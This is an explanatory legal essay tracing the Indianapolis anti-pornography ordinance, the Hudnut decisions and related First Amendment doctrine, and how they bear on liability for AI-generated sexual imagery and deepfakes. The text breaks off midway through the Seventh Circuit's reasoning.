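# The Indianapolis Anti-Pornography Ordinance and Liability for AI-Generated Sexual Imagery

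## What must a reader know about American speech law and AI image tools?

In 1984 Indianapolis passed an ordinance that gave pornography its own definition, treated it as discrimination against women, and let people sue those who made or sold it. Booksellers, publishers and readers challenged the ordinance in court before it could take effect. In *American Booksellers Association v. Hudnut* (1985), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the ordinance violated the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. The case is usually called *Hudnut*, after the mayor who was sued.

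The ordinance was based on the idea that producers of sexual material should pay for the harm it does. Victims and legislators now want to apply that idea to companies whose AI systems produce sexual pictures and stories on request, including pictures of real people who never agreed to them. How far *Hudnut* prevents this depends on a few First Amendment rules, what the software does, and who runs it.

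### Why a private lawsuit counts as government action

The First Amendment restrains government. Its text mentions only Congress, but the Fourteenth Amendment extends the rule to states and their cities. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), an overview written for members of Congress, explains that the rule mostly does not apply to private companies. An AI company that refuses to generate nudes therefore does not violate anyone's First Amendment rights.

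The First Amendment can limit lawsuits between private parties, as the Supreme Court held in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). L. B. Sullivan, the elected commissioner in charge of the Montgomery police, had sued the newspaper and four clergymen over a full-page civil rights advertisement that contained errors. For example, it said Martin Luther King had been arrested seven times, when the true figure was four. About 35 copies of the paper reached Montgomery County, and Sullivan made no effort to prove that he had lost any money. The jury awarded him the full $500,000 he had asked for. Alabama's highest court upheld the award and rejected the constitutional defense because, it reasoned, the Fourteenth Amendment applies to state action and not private action. The Supreme Court reversed that decision.

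The US Supreme Court reversed. Alabama's courts had exercised state power by applying a rule of state law to punish speech, even though they did so through a civil judgment and the rule came mostly from judges rather than a statute. A legislature therefore cannot escape the First Amendment by leaving enforcement to private plaintiffs, which is roughly what Indianapolis tried to do and what many proposals about AI would do.

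In *Sullivan*, the Court also refused to exempt a legal claim from constitutional limits because of its name. Libel, it wrote, has "no talismanic immunity from constitutional limitations." The same should hold for a claim labeled a civil rights violation or a product defect. The Court also gave no weight to the Times having charged for the advertisement, since publishers sell newspapers and books too. By the same logic, a subscription fee does not by itself strip an image service of whatever protection it has. Many suits over speech still succeed, but the legal rule the plaintiff relies on must pass the same constitutional tests as a criminal ban.

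### How courts test a law that restricts speech

A content-based law applies to speech because of its subject or message. For example, a law that forbids posters about elections but permits posters about concerts is content-based.

Viewpoint discrimination is narrower and worse because the government restricts one position on a subject and allows the opposite one. The judges in *Hudnut* gave an example from broadcasting. Regulators may keep vile language off the air at certain hours, but they could not ban crude descriptions of Republicans while permitting crude descriptions of Democrats. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court considered a Colorado law that let licensed counselors support a minor who was undergoing gender transition but forbade them to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Court held that the law discriminated by viewpoint when the state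 applied it to a counselor who only talked with clients.

The difference between content-based and viewpoint-based laws may decide cases about AI. Justice Elena Kagan joined the majority in *Chiles* and also wrote a concurrence, which the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reprinted in part. She wrote that Colorado's law would have posed "a different and more difficult question" if it had been content-based but viewpoint-neutral. A ban on realistic nude images of people who did not consent is content-based, since one must look at the picture to know whether the ban applies, but it is much harder to say which opinion the ban suppresses.

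Most content-based laws face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling public interest and that no less restrictive means would serve it. For example, a state that shuts down sexually explicit websites to shield children has to explain why checking visitors' ages would not be enough. Laws usually fail on this second requirement. The Congressional Research Service lists "eradicating discrimination" against a state's female citizens among the interests that the Supreme Court has accepted as compelling in at least some contexts. Indianapolis professed the same aim, but a city can have a compelling interest and still lose if a less restrictive law would serve it. Courts sometimes strike down laws that discriminate by viewpoint without applying this test.

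In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court set out three tests for laws that affect speech, from strictest to most lenient. Laws that target protected speech for its content get strict scrutiny, which the Court described as "almost always fatal in fact." Laws that burden protected speech only incidentally get intermediate scrutiny, which requires that they serve an important government interest and not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Laws that reach only unprotected speech need only a rational basis. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny to the Texas law in the case, which required pornographic websites to verify that visitors are adults, and upheld it. Much of the argument in speech cases is about which test applies, because that choice often determines the result.

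How a challenger frames the suit also matters. In a facial challenge, the challenger tries to have a law struck down as a whole. The First Amendment Encyclopedia gives the example of *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), in which the Supreme Court struck down federal provisions against "indecent" and "patently offensive" speech online. The counselor in *Chiles*, by contrast, objected only to the law as it applied to her own talk therapy. Courts dislike facial challenges, partly because judges must guess how officials will enforce the law and partly because a successful challenge blocks the law before anyone has tried to apply it lawfully.

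In speech cases, an exception called overbreadth makes such challenges easier. A law is void if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech relative to what it may validly forbid. In *Virginia v. Kevin Lamont Hicks*, the Supreme Court explained that showing this is enough to block all enforcement, so even someone whose own conduct the state could punish may benefit. The First Amendment Encyclopedia gives the example of *Thornhill v. Alabama* (1940), in which the Court struck down a ban on labor picketing because it covered peaceful, truthful discussion along with violence. A modern statute against "any altered image of a nude person" would have the same problem because it would cover medical illustrations and political cartoons.

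### Speech with little or no protection

These rules largely don't apply to some kinds of speech. In *Chiles* the Court described these as a few long-established categories, including fraud, defamation and fighting words, and refused to combine several old traditions into a broader new one. Proof that a new kind of speech does harm is therefore not enough to add it to these categories. Even within an unprotected category, the government may not single out particular ideas. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) the Court struck down a ban on fighting words because it covered only insults based on race, color, creed, religion or gender.

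Obscenity is the category closest to the Indianapolis ordinance, and people often confuse it with pornography in general. The controlling test comes from the Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973). A work is obscene only if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. Taken as a whole, it appeals to the "prurient interest," meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex as opposed to normal desire.
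2. It depicts or describes sexual conduct, of kinds that the law specifies, in a patently offensive way.
3. Taken as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Juries judge offensiveness by their own community's standards, not a national one, so the same picture could be obscene in one state and lawful in another. Sexual material that does not meet all three conditions is protected speech for adults, however explicit it is.

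Child pornography falls under a separate rule. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that states may ban sexual material made with real children even when it is not obscene, because making it involves abusing a child. The film is a lasting record of that abuse, each copy that circulates adds to the injury, and sales fund further production. The Court concluded that a state could attack distribution in order to stop production. In *Hudnut*, the Seventh Circuit read *Ferber* as an instance of a broader principle that a state with a strong interest in forbidding the conduct a film records may be able to restrict the film as well. That reasoning is clearly harder to apply to a picture that software generates without any child or camera.

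Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which involved a Ku Klux Klan leader, a state may punish advocacy of violence or lawbreaking as incitement only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. This test can cover a speaker who urges an angry crowd to burn down the house in front of them, but not a film that coarsens its audience over ten years, even if a viewer eventually commits an assault.

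Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. In *Sullivan*, also the leading case here, the Supreme Court held that a public official must prove "actual malice," meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to ill will. Actual malice is a fault requirement, a rule that makes a defendant liable only if it knew, intended, disregarded or should have known something. Private citizens who sue for defamation have less to prove, but on matters of public concern they must still prove some fault. If everyone who sees a fake nude knows that a computer made it, the picture may not count as a false statement of fact, even though the person in it may be humiliated.

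### What the software does

An image generator turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Most of the well-known ones began as diffusion models. Engineers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to an enormous number of captioned pictures and adjusting the model until it can predict the noise and remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in steps, using the prompt as a guide. It does not normally paste together pieces of stored photographs. The range of pictures it can make depends on its training pictures, and the company also filters prompts and results to restrict what customers receive.

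Many of these systems accept a photograph as well as words. A user can upload a picture, mark part of it and have the model redraw only that part. A user with a few dozen photographs of one person can often train an existing model a little further so that it can place that person in any scene the user describes.

A nudification tool packages this kind of editing for one purpose, making clothed people appear nude. The user uploads an ordinary picture of a clothed person, and the software replaces the clothing with a nude body that matches the pose, skin tone and lighting. The person's real face stays the same, but the software invents the body, since the camera never recorded what was under the clothes. The tool may be little more than a simple menu on top of a general-purpose image model. It differs from that model mainly in its design and in how its operator advertises it, and these differences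 may matter more to courts than to engineers.

### Who makes the picture, and who is in it

In 1984 it was fairly clear who had produced a pornographic film, but at least four parties are involved in making or distributing an AI-generated sexual image. The developer builds the model. The deployer offers it to the public through an app or website. The user types the prompt or uploads the photograph. The hosting platform is the social network, forum or website where other people can see the picture.

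One company can fill several of these roles. A firm that trains a model, sells access to it and runs a social network where customers post the results is developer, deployer and platform together. The roles can also belong to unconnected parties. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and a stranger may then use one to build a nudification app that the developer never hears of and could not switch off. The user knows whose photograph went in, while the developer of a downloadable model usually knows nothing about any particular picture. Fault requirements depend on such differences, and so does protection under Section 230, the 1996 federal statute that shields online services from liability for information supplied by someone else.

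A sexual image of a real person has an identifiable victim. Realistic fakes are commonly called deepfakes, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Political Deepfakes and Elections* defines them by their ability to make viewers believe that a real person said or did what they see. Sexual scenes with real people are by far the most common use, according to the same entry, and most state legislatures have outlawed them. Lawyers and legislators tend to use "sexual deepfake" to mean a realistic synthetic or altered image or video that shows an identifiable person nude or in sexual activity, whether or not it fools anyone. Sexual deepfakes belong to a larger class called nonconsensual intimate imagery, which also includes genuine private photographs that someone makes or shares without the subject's consent.

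A sexual image of an invented person depicts no one who could sue. Any complaint has to come from someone else, such as a viewer, a person whom a viewer later attacked, or the public at large, so it resembles the theory behind the ordinance. The line between real and invented people is not always clear. A face that a model made up may happen to resemble someone, and a user can describe a celebrity closely without naming them.

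AI-generated sexual text comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write it a word or word-fragment at a time. It can be about real or invented people. The obscenity test covers descriptions as well as depictions, so words alone can in theory be obscene, and the Indianapolis ordinance also applied to both words and pictures. But no one has to undress, pose or suffer to produce text, and a reader is unlikely to mistake it for a photograph.

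## What did the ordinance forbid, and who could sue whom?

### From Minneapolis to Indianapolis

The civil rights approach to pornography began with Linda Boreman's account of making *Deep Throat*, in which she appeared as Linda Lovelace. In a 1980 memoir, she wrote that her former husband had beaten and raped her and had forced her to make the film. Catharine MacKinnon, a feminist lawyer, and Andrea Dworkin, a feminist writer, discussed with her whether she could sue under federal civil rights law. The deadline to sue had passed and Boreman dropped the matter, but MacKinnon and Dworkin kept developing the legal theory.

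In the fall of 1983 the two women were teaching a course on pornography at the University of Minnesota when neighborhood activists in Minneapolis asked for their help against pornography shops. The city council hired them as consultants, and they drafted an amendment to the city's civil rights code. Boreman testified at the council's hearings, as did Edward Donnerstein, a University of Wisconsin researcher who studied pornography's effects on men, and Pauline Bart, a feminist sociologist from Chicago. The council passed the amendment on December 30, 1983. Mayor Donald Fraser vetoed it because he disagreed with the idea and did not want the city to spend years defending it in court. The council passed it again in July 1984, and Fraser vetoed it again.

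By July Indianapolis had its own version. *Awkward Alliances and the Indianapolis Anti-Pornography Ordinance of 1984* (Fox, 2021), a history thesis based partly on interviews with participants, traces how the draft got there. Mayor William Hudnut, a Republican and former Presbyterian minister, had received neighborhood complaints about adult businesses for years. Fox counted 56 adult bookstores, massage parlors and adult theaters in the city between 1981 and 1983, despite police raids. Early in 1984 Hudnut met a Minneapolis council member at a conference and asked her for a copy of the draft. He took it to Beulah Coughenour, a Republican councilwoman who had led Indiana's campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of sex equality. Coughenour brought in MacKinnon to help adapt the text, and the local prosecutor assigned his chief counsel, Deborah Daniels,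 to work with them.

The Indianapolis City-County Council, which governs both the city and the surrounding Marion County, voted on April 23, 1984. Its *Minutes of the City-County Council and Special Service District Councils* (1984) record 24 votes in favor and 5 against. William Marsh, a law professor, told the members that the Supreme Court was very unlikely to uphold the ordinance. Coughenour replied that it was a new concept and "deserves its day in court." Hudnut signed the ordinance on May 1. Media Coalition, a group that defends free speech on behalf of booksellers and publishers, sued the same day, less than 90 minutes later by Fox's account. The council amended the ordinance on June 11, and Hudnut signed the amendments on June 15. The courts struck down this amended version.

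Newspapers at the time emphasized an alliance between feminists and the religious right. *The Economic-Liberty Approach of the First Amendment* (Baranetsky, 2012) describes a national split in which radical feminists attacked pornography as a cause of inequality, while "pro-sex" feminists defended it as a way for women to claim sexual freedom. Both sides appealed to equality. The paper calls the religious right's support for the radical side tacit, but in Indianapolis it was open. Members of a large Baptist congregation packed the council chamber for the vote, and the Encyclopedia of Indianapolis reports that several ministers brought dozens of their followers to testify at the hearings.

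Fox agrees that there was an alliance, but she argues that it was between local conservatives and a single feminist, MacKinnon, and that no local women's group backed the ordinance. The Indiana branch of the National Organization for Women said it opposed pornography but the ordinance appeared unconstitutional. According to Fox, Coughenour told MacKinnon that religious fundamentalists had no part in the effort. Fox's evidence supports the view that conservatives who had failed to close the shops by other means adopted a feminist text because it offered a new legal route.

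### Pornography as a practice of inequality

MacKinnon and Dworkin held that pornography is something people do to women, and that the law should treat it like other discrimination. The Indianapolis ordinance therefore listed pornography as a discriminatory practice, alongside refusing someone a job because of race and steering home buyers away from a street because of its residents' religion.

In the law review article that Judge Frank Easterbrook quoted in the Seventh Circuit's opinion, MacKinnon wrote that pornography makes dominance and submission sexually exciting, and that men who learn desire from it come to see women as people who want to be dominated. "Men treat women as who they see women as being," she wrote, and because men hold more power, their view largely determines how women can live. On this account, pornography works more like training than persuasion. A film can shape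 how a viewer sees women without containing any argument that they are inferior, and without the viewer believing one.

The ordinance mixes two claims. The first is the causal claim that men who watch pornography treat women worse afterward. The second is that making and selling pornography is itself an act of subordination, whatever any viewer does afterward. The council moved toward the second claim between April and June. In April it found that pornography was discrimination "because its effect is to deny women equal opportunities in society." In June it dropped the reference to effect and called pornography a discriminatory practice "which denies women equal opportunities." But it still made causal claims, adding findings that pornography promotes rape, battery, child abuse, kidnapping and prostitution.

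Experiments can test only the causal claim. Donnerstein spoke in Indianapolis too, on the night of the vote, after telling the council he had not read the proposal. He said that normal men become sexually aroused by a violent rape scene in which the woman shows pleasure, and then feel less sympathy for her. He attributed this to the portrayal of people enjoying violence, not to explicitness. His evidence therefore gave some support to a law against films that show women enjoying rape, but very little to one against films in which women merely pose submissively.

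Obscenity law rests instead on the theory that the law should protect a community's moral standards. Reason's *Porn Busters* (1985) explained that such laws normally make it a crime to distribute the material, whereas Indianapolis created a civil claim for sex discrimination. The ordinance used none of the three conditions in the *Miller* test, so a work's serious artistic or political value was no defense. MacKinnon defended this by asking, if a woman is subjected, "why should it matter that the work has other ..."

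The shift from morality to harm had practical advantages for the city's lawyers. Daniels told Fox that she considered the moral approach unworkable. If the city relied on harm, nobody would have to prove a film obscene.

### What counted as pornography

The ordinance defined pornography as "the graphic sexually explicit subordination of women, whether in pictures or in words." To qualify, a work also had to present women in at least one of six ways:

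1. as sexual objects who enjoy pain or humiliation;
2. as sexual objects who feel sexual pleasure in being raped;
3. as sexual objects tied up, cut up, mutilated, bruised or otherwise hurt, or as severed body parts;
4. as penetrated by objects or animals;
5. in scenes of degradation, injury or torture, or as filthy, inferior, bleeding or bruised, where the context makes these conditions sexual;
6. as sexual objects for domination, conquest, exploitation, possession or use, or in postures of servility, submission or display.

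A work that treated men, children or transsexuals in any of these ways also counted.

Material had to meet both halves of the definition to count as pornography. A photograph of a woman in a "posture of display" did not qualify unless it was also graphic, sexually explicit subordination. But the ordinance never defined subordination, so that requirement did little to narrow the list. In April the council defined "sexually explicit" as actual or simulated intercourse or the uncovered display of the genitals, buttocks or anus, but it deleted that definition in June without replacing it.

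The sixth category, on domination and display, is much broader than the others, and the council was uneasy about it. The Minneapolis draft had nine categories, including women presented as "whores by nature" and women reduced to their body parts, and Indianapolis left out several of the nonviolent ones. On the night of the April vote, a councilman moved to delete the sixth category as well, and his colleagues agreed unanimously, so the ordinance Hudnut signed in May had only five. The June amendments restored the sixth but gave it a defense that made it useless against most sellers.

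### The four wrongs

The ordinance prohibited trafficking in pornography, coercing someone into a pornographic performance, forcing pornography on someone, and assaulting someone as a direct result of specific pornography. "Trafficking" meant producing, selling, exhibiting or distributing pornography. Each wrong had its own rules on who could complain and against whom.

| Wrong | Who could complain | Against whom | Did damages depend on what the defendant knew? |
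|---|---|---|---|
| Trafficking | Any woman; a man, child or transsexual who proved injury of the kind women suffer | Makers, sellers, exhibitors, distributors | Yes |
| Coercion into performance | The person coerced | Whoever did the coercing; makers, sellers, exhibitors, distributors | No |
| Forcing on a person | The person forced to see or read it | Whoever did the forcing; the institution where it happened | No |
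| Assault caused by pornography | The person attacked or injured | The attacker; makers, sellers, exhibitors, distributors | Yes for sellers, exhibitors and distributors; no for makers |

The trafficking claim was the broadest because it needed no individual victim. A woman could file "as a woman acting against the subordination of women" without having seen the material or met anyone who had. She had to prove only that it fit the ordinance's definition of pornography and that the defendant had made, sold, shown or distributed it. Public and university libraries could keep pornography on open shelves for study, but a "special display" of it was sex discrimination. The ordinance also forbade private clubs formed to traffic in pornography. Isolated passages did not make a work actionable, which gave some protection to a long novel with one brutal scene. The encyclopedia entry *Pornography and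 Feminism* notes that this limit applied only to trafficking, so a single passage could still support a complaint about forcing pornography on someone.

To win a coercion claim, a performer had to prove that someone had coerced, intimidated or tricked her into performing. The ordinance listed thirteen facts that would not defeat her claim, including that she had signed a contract, accepted payment, posed for sexual pictures before, worked as a prostitute or shown no resistance on the set, and that nobody had used force, threats or weapons. The drafters wanted to stop defendants from winning merely by producing a signed release, since a coerced performer would also have signed one. The list also covered a performer who had agreed to one use of a performance that someone later "changed into pornography." The injury could date from any later appearance or sale of the film, so a new sale could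 revive an old claim.

The ordinance forbade forcing pornography on a person at work, in education, at home or in any public place, but it did not define "forcing." Easterbrook noted that, by MacKinnon's account, the term would cover pornography shown to medical students as part of their training or given to language students to translate.

Causation was hard to prove in assault cases. The victim had to show that "specific pornography" had directly caused the attack, so evidence that pornography in general makes men more violent would not have been enough. She had to identify a particular film or magazine, show that her attacker had seen it, and give some reason to think that he would not otherwise have attacked her. Her case would have been strongest if the crime copied an unusual scene in detail. The council also barred damages for anything made, distributed, sold or exhibited before the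 ordinance took effect.

### What the defendant had to know

As a general rule, it was no defense to any of the four wrongs that the defendant did not know or intend that the material was pornography. The rule had no exceptions in April, and Marsh had objected to the council that the ordinance imposed strict liability, meaning liability without fault.

The June amendments added a fault requirement that applied only to damages. To recover damages for trafficking, a complainant had to prove that the defendant "knew or had reason to know that the materials were pornography." A victim seeking damages from a seller, exhibitor or distributor over an assault had to prove the same thing. The requirement did not mention makers, and Easterbrook concluded that "by implication" a victim could recover from a maker without proving any knowledge. The drafters may have assumed that people who make a film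 know what is in it, while a shopkeeper with thousands of titles may not.

Published copies of this clause differ. Judge Sarah Evans Barker, who decided the case in the trial court in 1984, quoted it without the words that protect sellers in assault cases. GreenPolicy360's *Indianapolis, IN Human Relations and Equal Opportunity*, an online copy of the amended chapter, includes those words. Easterbrook also described the clause as including this protection, so the words almost certainly belong there.

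To be liable for damages, a seller needed knowledge only of what the material was. A shop owner who knew that a film met the definition could owe damages for a customer's assault even if nothing about the customer had seemed dangerous. The city could obtain an order to stop selling even against a seller who did not know the material met the definition.

The clause did not cover coercion or forcing. On a literal reading, a shop that sold a film made under coercion could owe the performer damages even if it did not know about the coercion and had no reason to think the film was pornography. No court had to decide whether that reading was correct.

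The special defense for the sixth category applied only to trafficking. If everything in the complaint was pornography solely because it showed women in postures of submission or display, or as objects for domination or use, the trafficking claim failed, and the city could not even order the defendant to stop. The same material could still support a complaint about coercion, forcing or assault. Most ordinary pornographic magazines would probably have fit the sixth category if they fit any, so the defense shielded much of the trade from trafficking claims, the broadest kind.

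### From complaint to court

Under the amended ordinance, women would have begun with a complaint to the city's office of equal opportunity, though people often describe the ordinance as giving them a right to sue. The office already handled complaints about discrimination in jobs and housing. Members of the advisory board that oversaw such cases could also file complaints, as could the office's employees. Sam Jones of the Indianapolis Urban League, a civil rights group, feared that the new work would force the office to cut back its investigations of racial and sexual discrimination.

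The office had ten working days to begin investigating a complaint and thirty to report to a panel of three board members. If the panel found reasonable cause, it could send the parties to a private conciliation meeting. If conciliation failed, or the panel thought it pointless, a committee could hold a public hearing where both sides could have lawyers and call witnesses. The complainant needed to show only that the violation had more likely than not occurred.

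The committee could order a defendant who lost at the hearing to stop, compensate the complainant for losses, post notices about the county's equal opportunity policy and file regular proof that it was complying. It could also make a business with a city or county license explain why it should keep it, a serious threat to a shop or theater. The defendant faced no prison term or criminal record. Either side could appeal to the full board.

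In ordinary discrimination cases, an agency's decision took effect at once unless a court suspended it. The council added safeguards for pornography cases. A court reviewing any of these cases would hear it afresh. After a finding of trafficking, or a finding that a seller, exhibitor or distributor was responsible for an assault, the board had to go to court within ten days and prove the violation again. No injunction could be issued until the court had made its final ruling, and it could cover only the particular materials the court had found unlawful.

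These extra steps gave sellers much more protection than other defendants had. Anyone found responsible for coercion or forcing, and any maker found responsible for an assault, had to take the case to court themselves rather than wait for the board to do it, and the order against them stood in the meantime unless a judge suspended it.

### One film, four complaints

Suppose the ordinance had taken effect and a video shop in Indianapolis then sold copies of a new film from a California producer. In its central scenes, a man ties up a woman and beats her, and she appears to enjoy it. The film would fit the first and third categories if a tribunal considered it graphic, sexually explicit subordination.

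A woman who has read about the film but never watched it files a trafficking complaint against the shop and the producer. If she wins before the board, the board must sue within ten days, and the shop may keep selling the film until the court rules. The court could ban sales of that film but not of the shop's other stock. Damages would require proof that the shop knew or had reason to know what the film was. A picture of the bound woman on the box would probably be enough, but a plain box with a vague title might not be. Even then, the complainant would have little to collect, because compensation covered losses and she has suffered none she could easily quantify.

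The actress then says that the director threatened her. She can file a complaint against the director, the producer and the shop. The producer shows her contract and proof that she was paid. Neither is a defense, but she still has to prove the threats. If she does, the wording of the ordinance would let her recover damages from the shop as well, even though it didn't help make the film and couldn't have found out how the director had treated her.

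Next, a customer takes the film to work and plays it in the break room, where a colleague cannot avoid it. She could bring a complaint against the customer and perhaps their employer, but not against the shop, because a complaint about forcing could name only the person who did it and the institution. The shop could be named if it had played the film on a screen facing the street, since forcing could also take place in public.

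Finally, another customer watches the film and attacks a woman, tying her up in the way the film shows. She can seek damages from him, the shop and the producer if she proves that the film directly caused the attack. To recover damages from the shop, she must also show that it knew or had reason to know that the film was pornography, but she does not have to show this for the producer. If the producer had made the film before the ordinance took effect, she could not recover damages from the producer, but the shop would still be liable for a copy sold afterward.

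If the actress instead only posed submissively, and the film fell within the sixth category alone, the woman who filed the first complaint would lose immediately. The actress, the colleague in the break room and the victim of the assault could still bring their complaints.

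## Why did the courts strike the ordinance down?

### A suit before anyone had complained

The courts stopped the ordinance before it took effect, so nobody filed a complaint under it. The judges had only its text, the council's findings and the arguments of people who expected to be its targets to consider.

Most of the ten plaintiffs, whom Barker listed in her findings, dealt in mainstream material. The American Booksellers Association had about 5,200 members, and a publishers' association represented the companies that issued most of the country's books. Groups of magazine distributors and college stores also sued, along with the Freedom to Read Foundation, an offshoot of the American Library Association. The local plaintiffs included Koch News Company, a wholesaler that carried Bibles and school books, and Video Shack, which had three shops in the city. The only individual plaintiff was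 Kelly Bentley, an Indianapolis woman who read books and watched films. The defendants were the officials responsible for enforcing the ordinance. MacKinnon filed a brief supporting them, and the American Civil Liberties Union filed one for the plaintiffs.

These plaintiffs could base their case on mainstream books and films rather than on what adult bookstores sold. Media Coalition's *U.S. Judge Strikes Down Feminist Pornography Law in Indianapolis* (1985) lists works the booksellers thought the definition might cover, including *The Witches of Eastwick*, the James Bond novels and *Last Tango in Paris*. Easterbrook added "Leda and the Swan," a W. B. Yeats poem in which Zeus, as a swan, impregnates a woman who seems to be subordinate. He also acknowledged that the plaintiffs' wares included hard-core films.

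A federal court will hear a challenge only from someone with a stake in the outcome. Bentley and many of the booksellers had a stake because the ordinance would have restricted what they could read or sell, so they did not need the special rule for challenges to overbroad laws.

The case also had to be ripe, because a court may refuse to rule while the issues are poorly formed or the law's application is uncertain. Easterbrook pointed to *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), in which the Supreme Court found a suit ripe although the challenged law would not take effect for two years. The judges could decide the Indianapolis case from the text, so they would have learned nothing by waiting. Meanwhile, booksellers afraid of owing damages would have held back anything that might count as pornography. Barker had likewise written that plaintiffs need not wait for a proceeding against them before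 challenging a law.

The last possible obstacle to striking the ordinance down was abstention, which means waiting for a state court to interpret an unclear law in case its reading removes the constitutional problem. Easterbrook saw no reason to wait because he considered the ordinance "all too clear." A state court could not treat it as an ordinary obscenity law, because Indiana already had one and the council had deliberately written something different.

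Because the suit came so early, neither court was deciding the claim of a performer whom a director had threatened, or of a woman whose attacker had copied a film. The city had to defend its definition of pornography in the abstract, and the plaintiffs could cite works by Yeats and Joyce that it might cover.

### Barker's ruling

Judge Barker, a Reagan appointee, ruled on November 19, 1984, without a trial. According to the American Booksellers Association, it was her first case as a judge. The plaintiffs had asked for summary judgment, which a court may grant when the parties do not dispute any fact that matters. At the hearing on July 30, the city's lawyers asked for summary judgment in their own favor, so both sides were treating the case as a question of law.

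The city mainly argued that the ordinance regulated conduct, because making and selling pornography were themselves acts of subordination. The First Amendment would have been a much smaller obstacle if the court had agreed, but Barker did not. In a passage that Media Coalition quotes, she wrote that by outlawing the "graphically depicted subordination of women" the council had sought "to suppress speech." Calling the speech sex discrimination did not change what the council was regulating, just as calling a claim libel had not exempted it from the Constitution in *Sullivan*.

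Because the ordinance also reached well beyond obscenity and the other unprotected categories of speech, Barker asked whether the city had a compelling interest. She accepted that government has a recognized interest in preventing sex discrimination, but held that it did not outweigh the constitutional interest in free speech. The city had relied on *Ferber*, the child pornography case, but Barker answered that adult women do not, as a matter of law or public policy, need the kind of protection that the law has long given children.

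She found three further defects, which Easterbrook listed in his summary of her ruling:

- The ordinance was vague. A law is unconstitutionally vague when ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and this one never defined "subordination," the word on which everything else depended.
- It was overbroad, because it covered a great deal of protected speech.
- It created a prior restraint, meaning that it let the government stop speech in advance and not merely penalize it afterward.

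The ordinance required a court ruling before the board could stop sales in trafficking cases, but it had no such safeguard for coercion and forcing cases, which helps explain the prior restraint finding.

Barker permanently blocked enforcement. She also told the ordinance's supporters that free speech was "a long tested and worthy ally" of people trying to change society. Many feminist opponents of the ordinance had said the same.

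She also ordered the city to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees. By May 1985 the plaintiffs had applied for $73,000, according to Media Coalition. The organization also reported that at least half a dozen other cities had seemed likely to pass similar laws before the ruling, and that none had done so since. Media Coalition was a party to the fight and wanted to discourage those cities, but the expense was a real consideration for them.

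### Why the missing obscenity test mattered

Indianapolis appealed to the Seventh Circuit. Judges Frank Easterbrook, Richard Cudahy and Luther Swygert heard the case on June 4, 1985, and affirmed Barker's judgment on August 27. Easterbrook wrote the opinion, and his reasoning differed from hers.

Easterbrook first noted that the ordinance used none of the conditions in the *Miller* test for obscenity and applied to particular depictions rather than to the work as a whole. He said it was unclear how Indianapolis would treat Joyce's *Ulysses* or Homer's *Iliad*, since both show women as submissive objects of conquest.

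The city and its supporters called these omissions strengths because they wanted to prevent harm to women rather than uphold a community's moral standards. This position was coherent, but it meant that the city could not rely on the cases that permit obscenity laws and had to defend the ordinance as a restriction on protected speech.

Writing for the Seventh Circuit, Easterbrook objected mainly to the principle by which the ordinance sorted speech. Media Coalition's summary of the case leaves this out and attributes the outcome to overbreadth and the missing *Miller* elements, as the booksellers had argued. A legislature can often cure overbreadth by narrowing a law. The council could, for example, have deleted the category on submission and display and protected works of serious value, but those changes would not have answered Easterbrook's objection.

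### What made it viewpoint discrimination

Whether a sexually explicit film was lawful under the ordinance depended on how it portrayed women. A film in which the man and woman treated each other as equals was lawful however graphic it was, but an equally explicit film in which the woman was submissive and enjoyed being humiliated could be pornography however great its artistic or political merit. Easterbrook called this "thought control" because the city had established an approved view of how women may react to sex and how the sexes may relate to each other, and only people who held that view could use sexual images to express their views.

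All six categories applied only to material that also amounted to "subordination," and a tribunal could hardly decide whether a scene subordinated women without asking what it implied about them. This was true even of categories that look neutral when read alone, such as penetration by an object, which is a subject rather than an opinion.

Feminist opponents also pointed out to the court that much radical feminist literature is itself explicit and depicts women in ways the ordinance prohibited. This supports the charge that the ordinance was too broad, but it is harder to reconcile with the charge of viewpoint discrimination. If the ordinance also covered a novel that described a rape in order to condemn it, then it restricted both sides of the argument. Easterbrook's reading avoids this difficulty because it makes the ordinance's application depend on the author's perspective. The words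 "presented as sexual objects who enjoy pain" favor that reading, since a novel condemning rape would not normally present its victim that way.

Easterbrook based the rule against preferring viewpoints on *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943). In that case the Supreme Court held that schools could not compel children to salute the flag, and said that no official may prescribe what is orthodox in politics, religion or other matters of opinion. Easterbrook gave examples of what the First Amendment already protected. The Ku Klux Klan may spread its ideas, and Nazis may march through a city with a large Jewish population. People may campaign to repeal equal opportunity laws or to take the vote away from women. It would be strange if someone could openly demand that women lose their political rights but could not make a film that implied they were inferior.

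Under Easterbrook's approach, once the court found that the city was choosing between viewpoints, the strength of the city's reasons no longer mattered. He said explicitly that he was not trying to balance the arguments for and against the ordinance. Barker, by contrast, had asked whether the city's interest was strong enough, which left open the possibility that a better case for the ordinance might succeed.

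### Why accepting the harm did not save the ordinance

Indianapolis responded to the charge that the ordinance was thought control with MacKinnon's theory that pornography conditions men instead of persuading them. The city argued that pornography should therefore be treated as an injury rather than an idea.

Easterbrook found the ordinance unconstitutional even though he wrote, "we accept the premises of this legislation." He agreed that depictions of subordination tend to perpetuate subordination, and that women's subordinate status leads to lower pay and insults at work, injury at home, and battery and rape on the streets. He also supplied arguments for the city, noting that people raised in a religion tend to accept it without independent examination. People taught from birth that Black people were fit only for slavery, he added, rarely rebelled against that belief, which helped sustain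 an enormously harmful institution for centuries. He thought words and images affect people subconsciously before they persuade anyone consciously.

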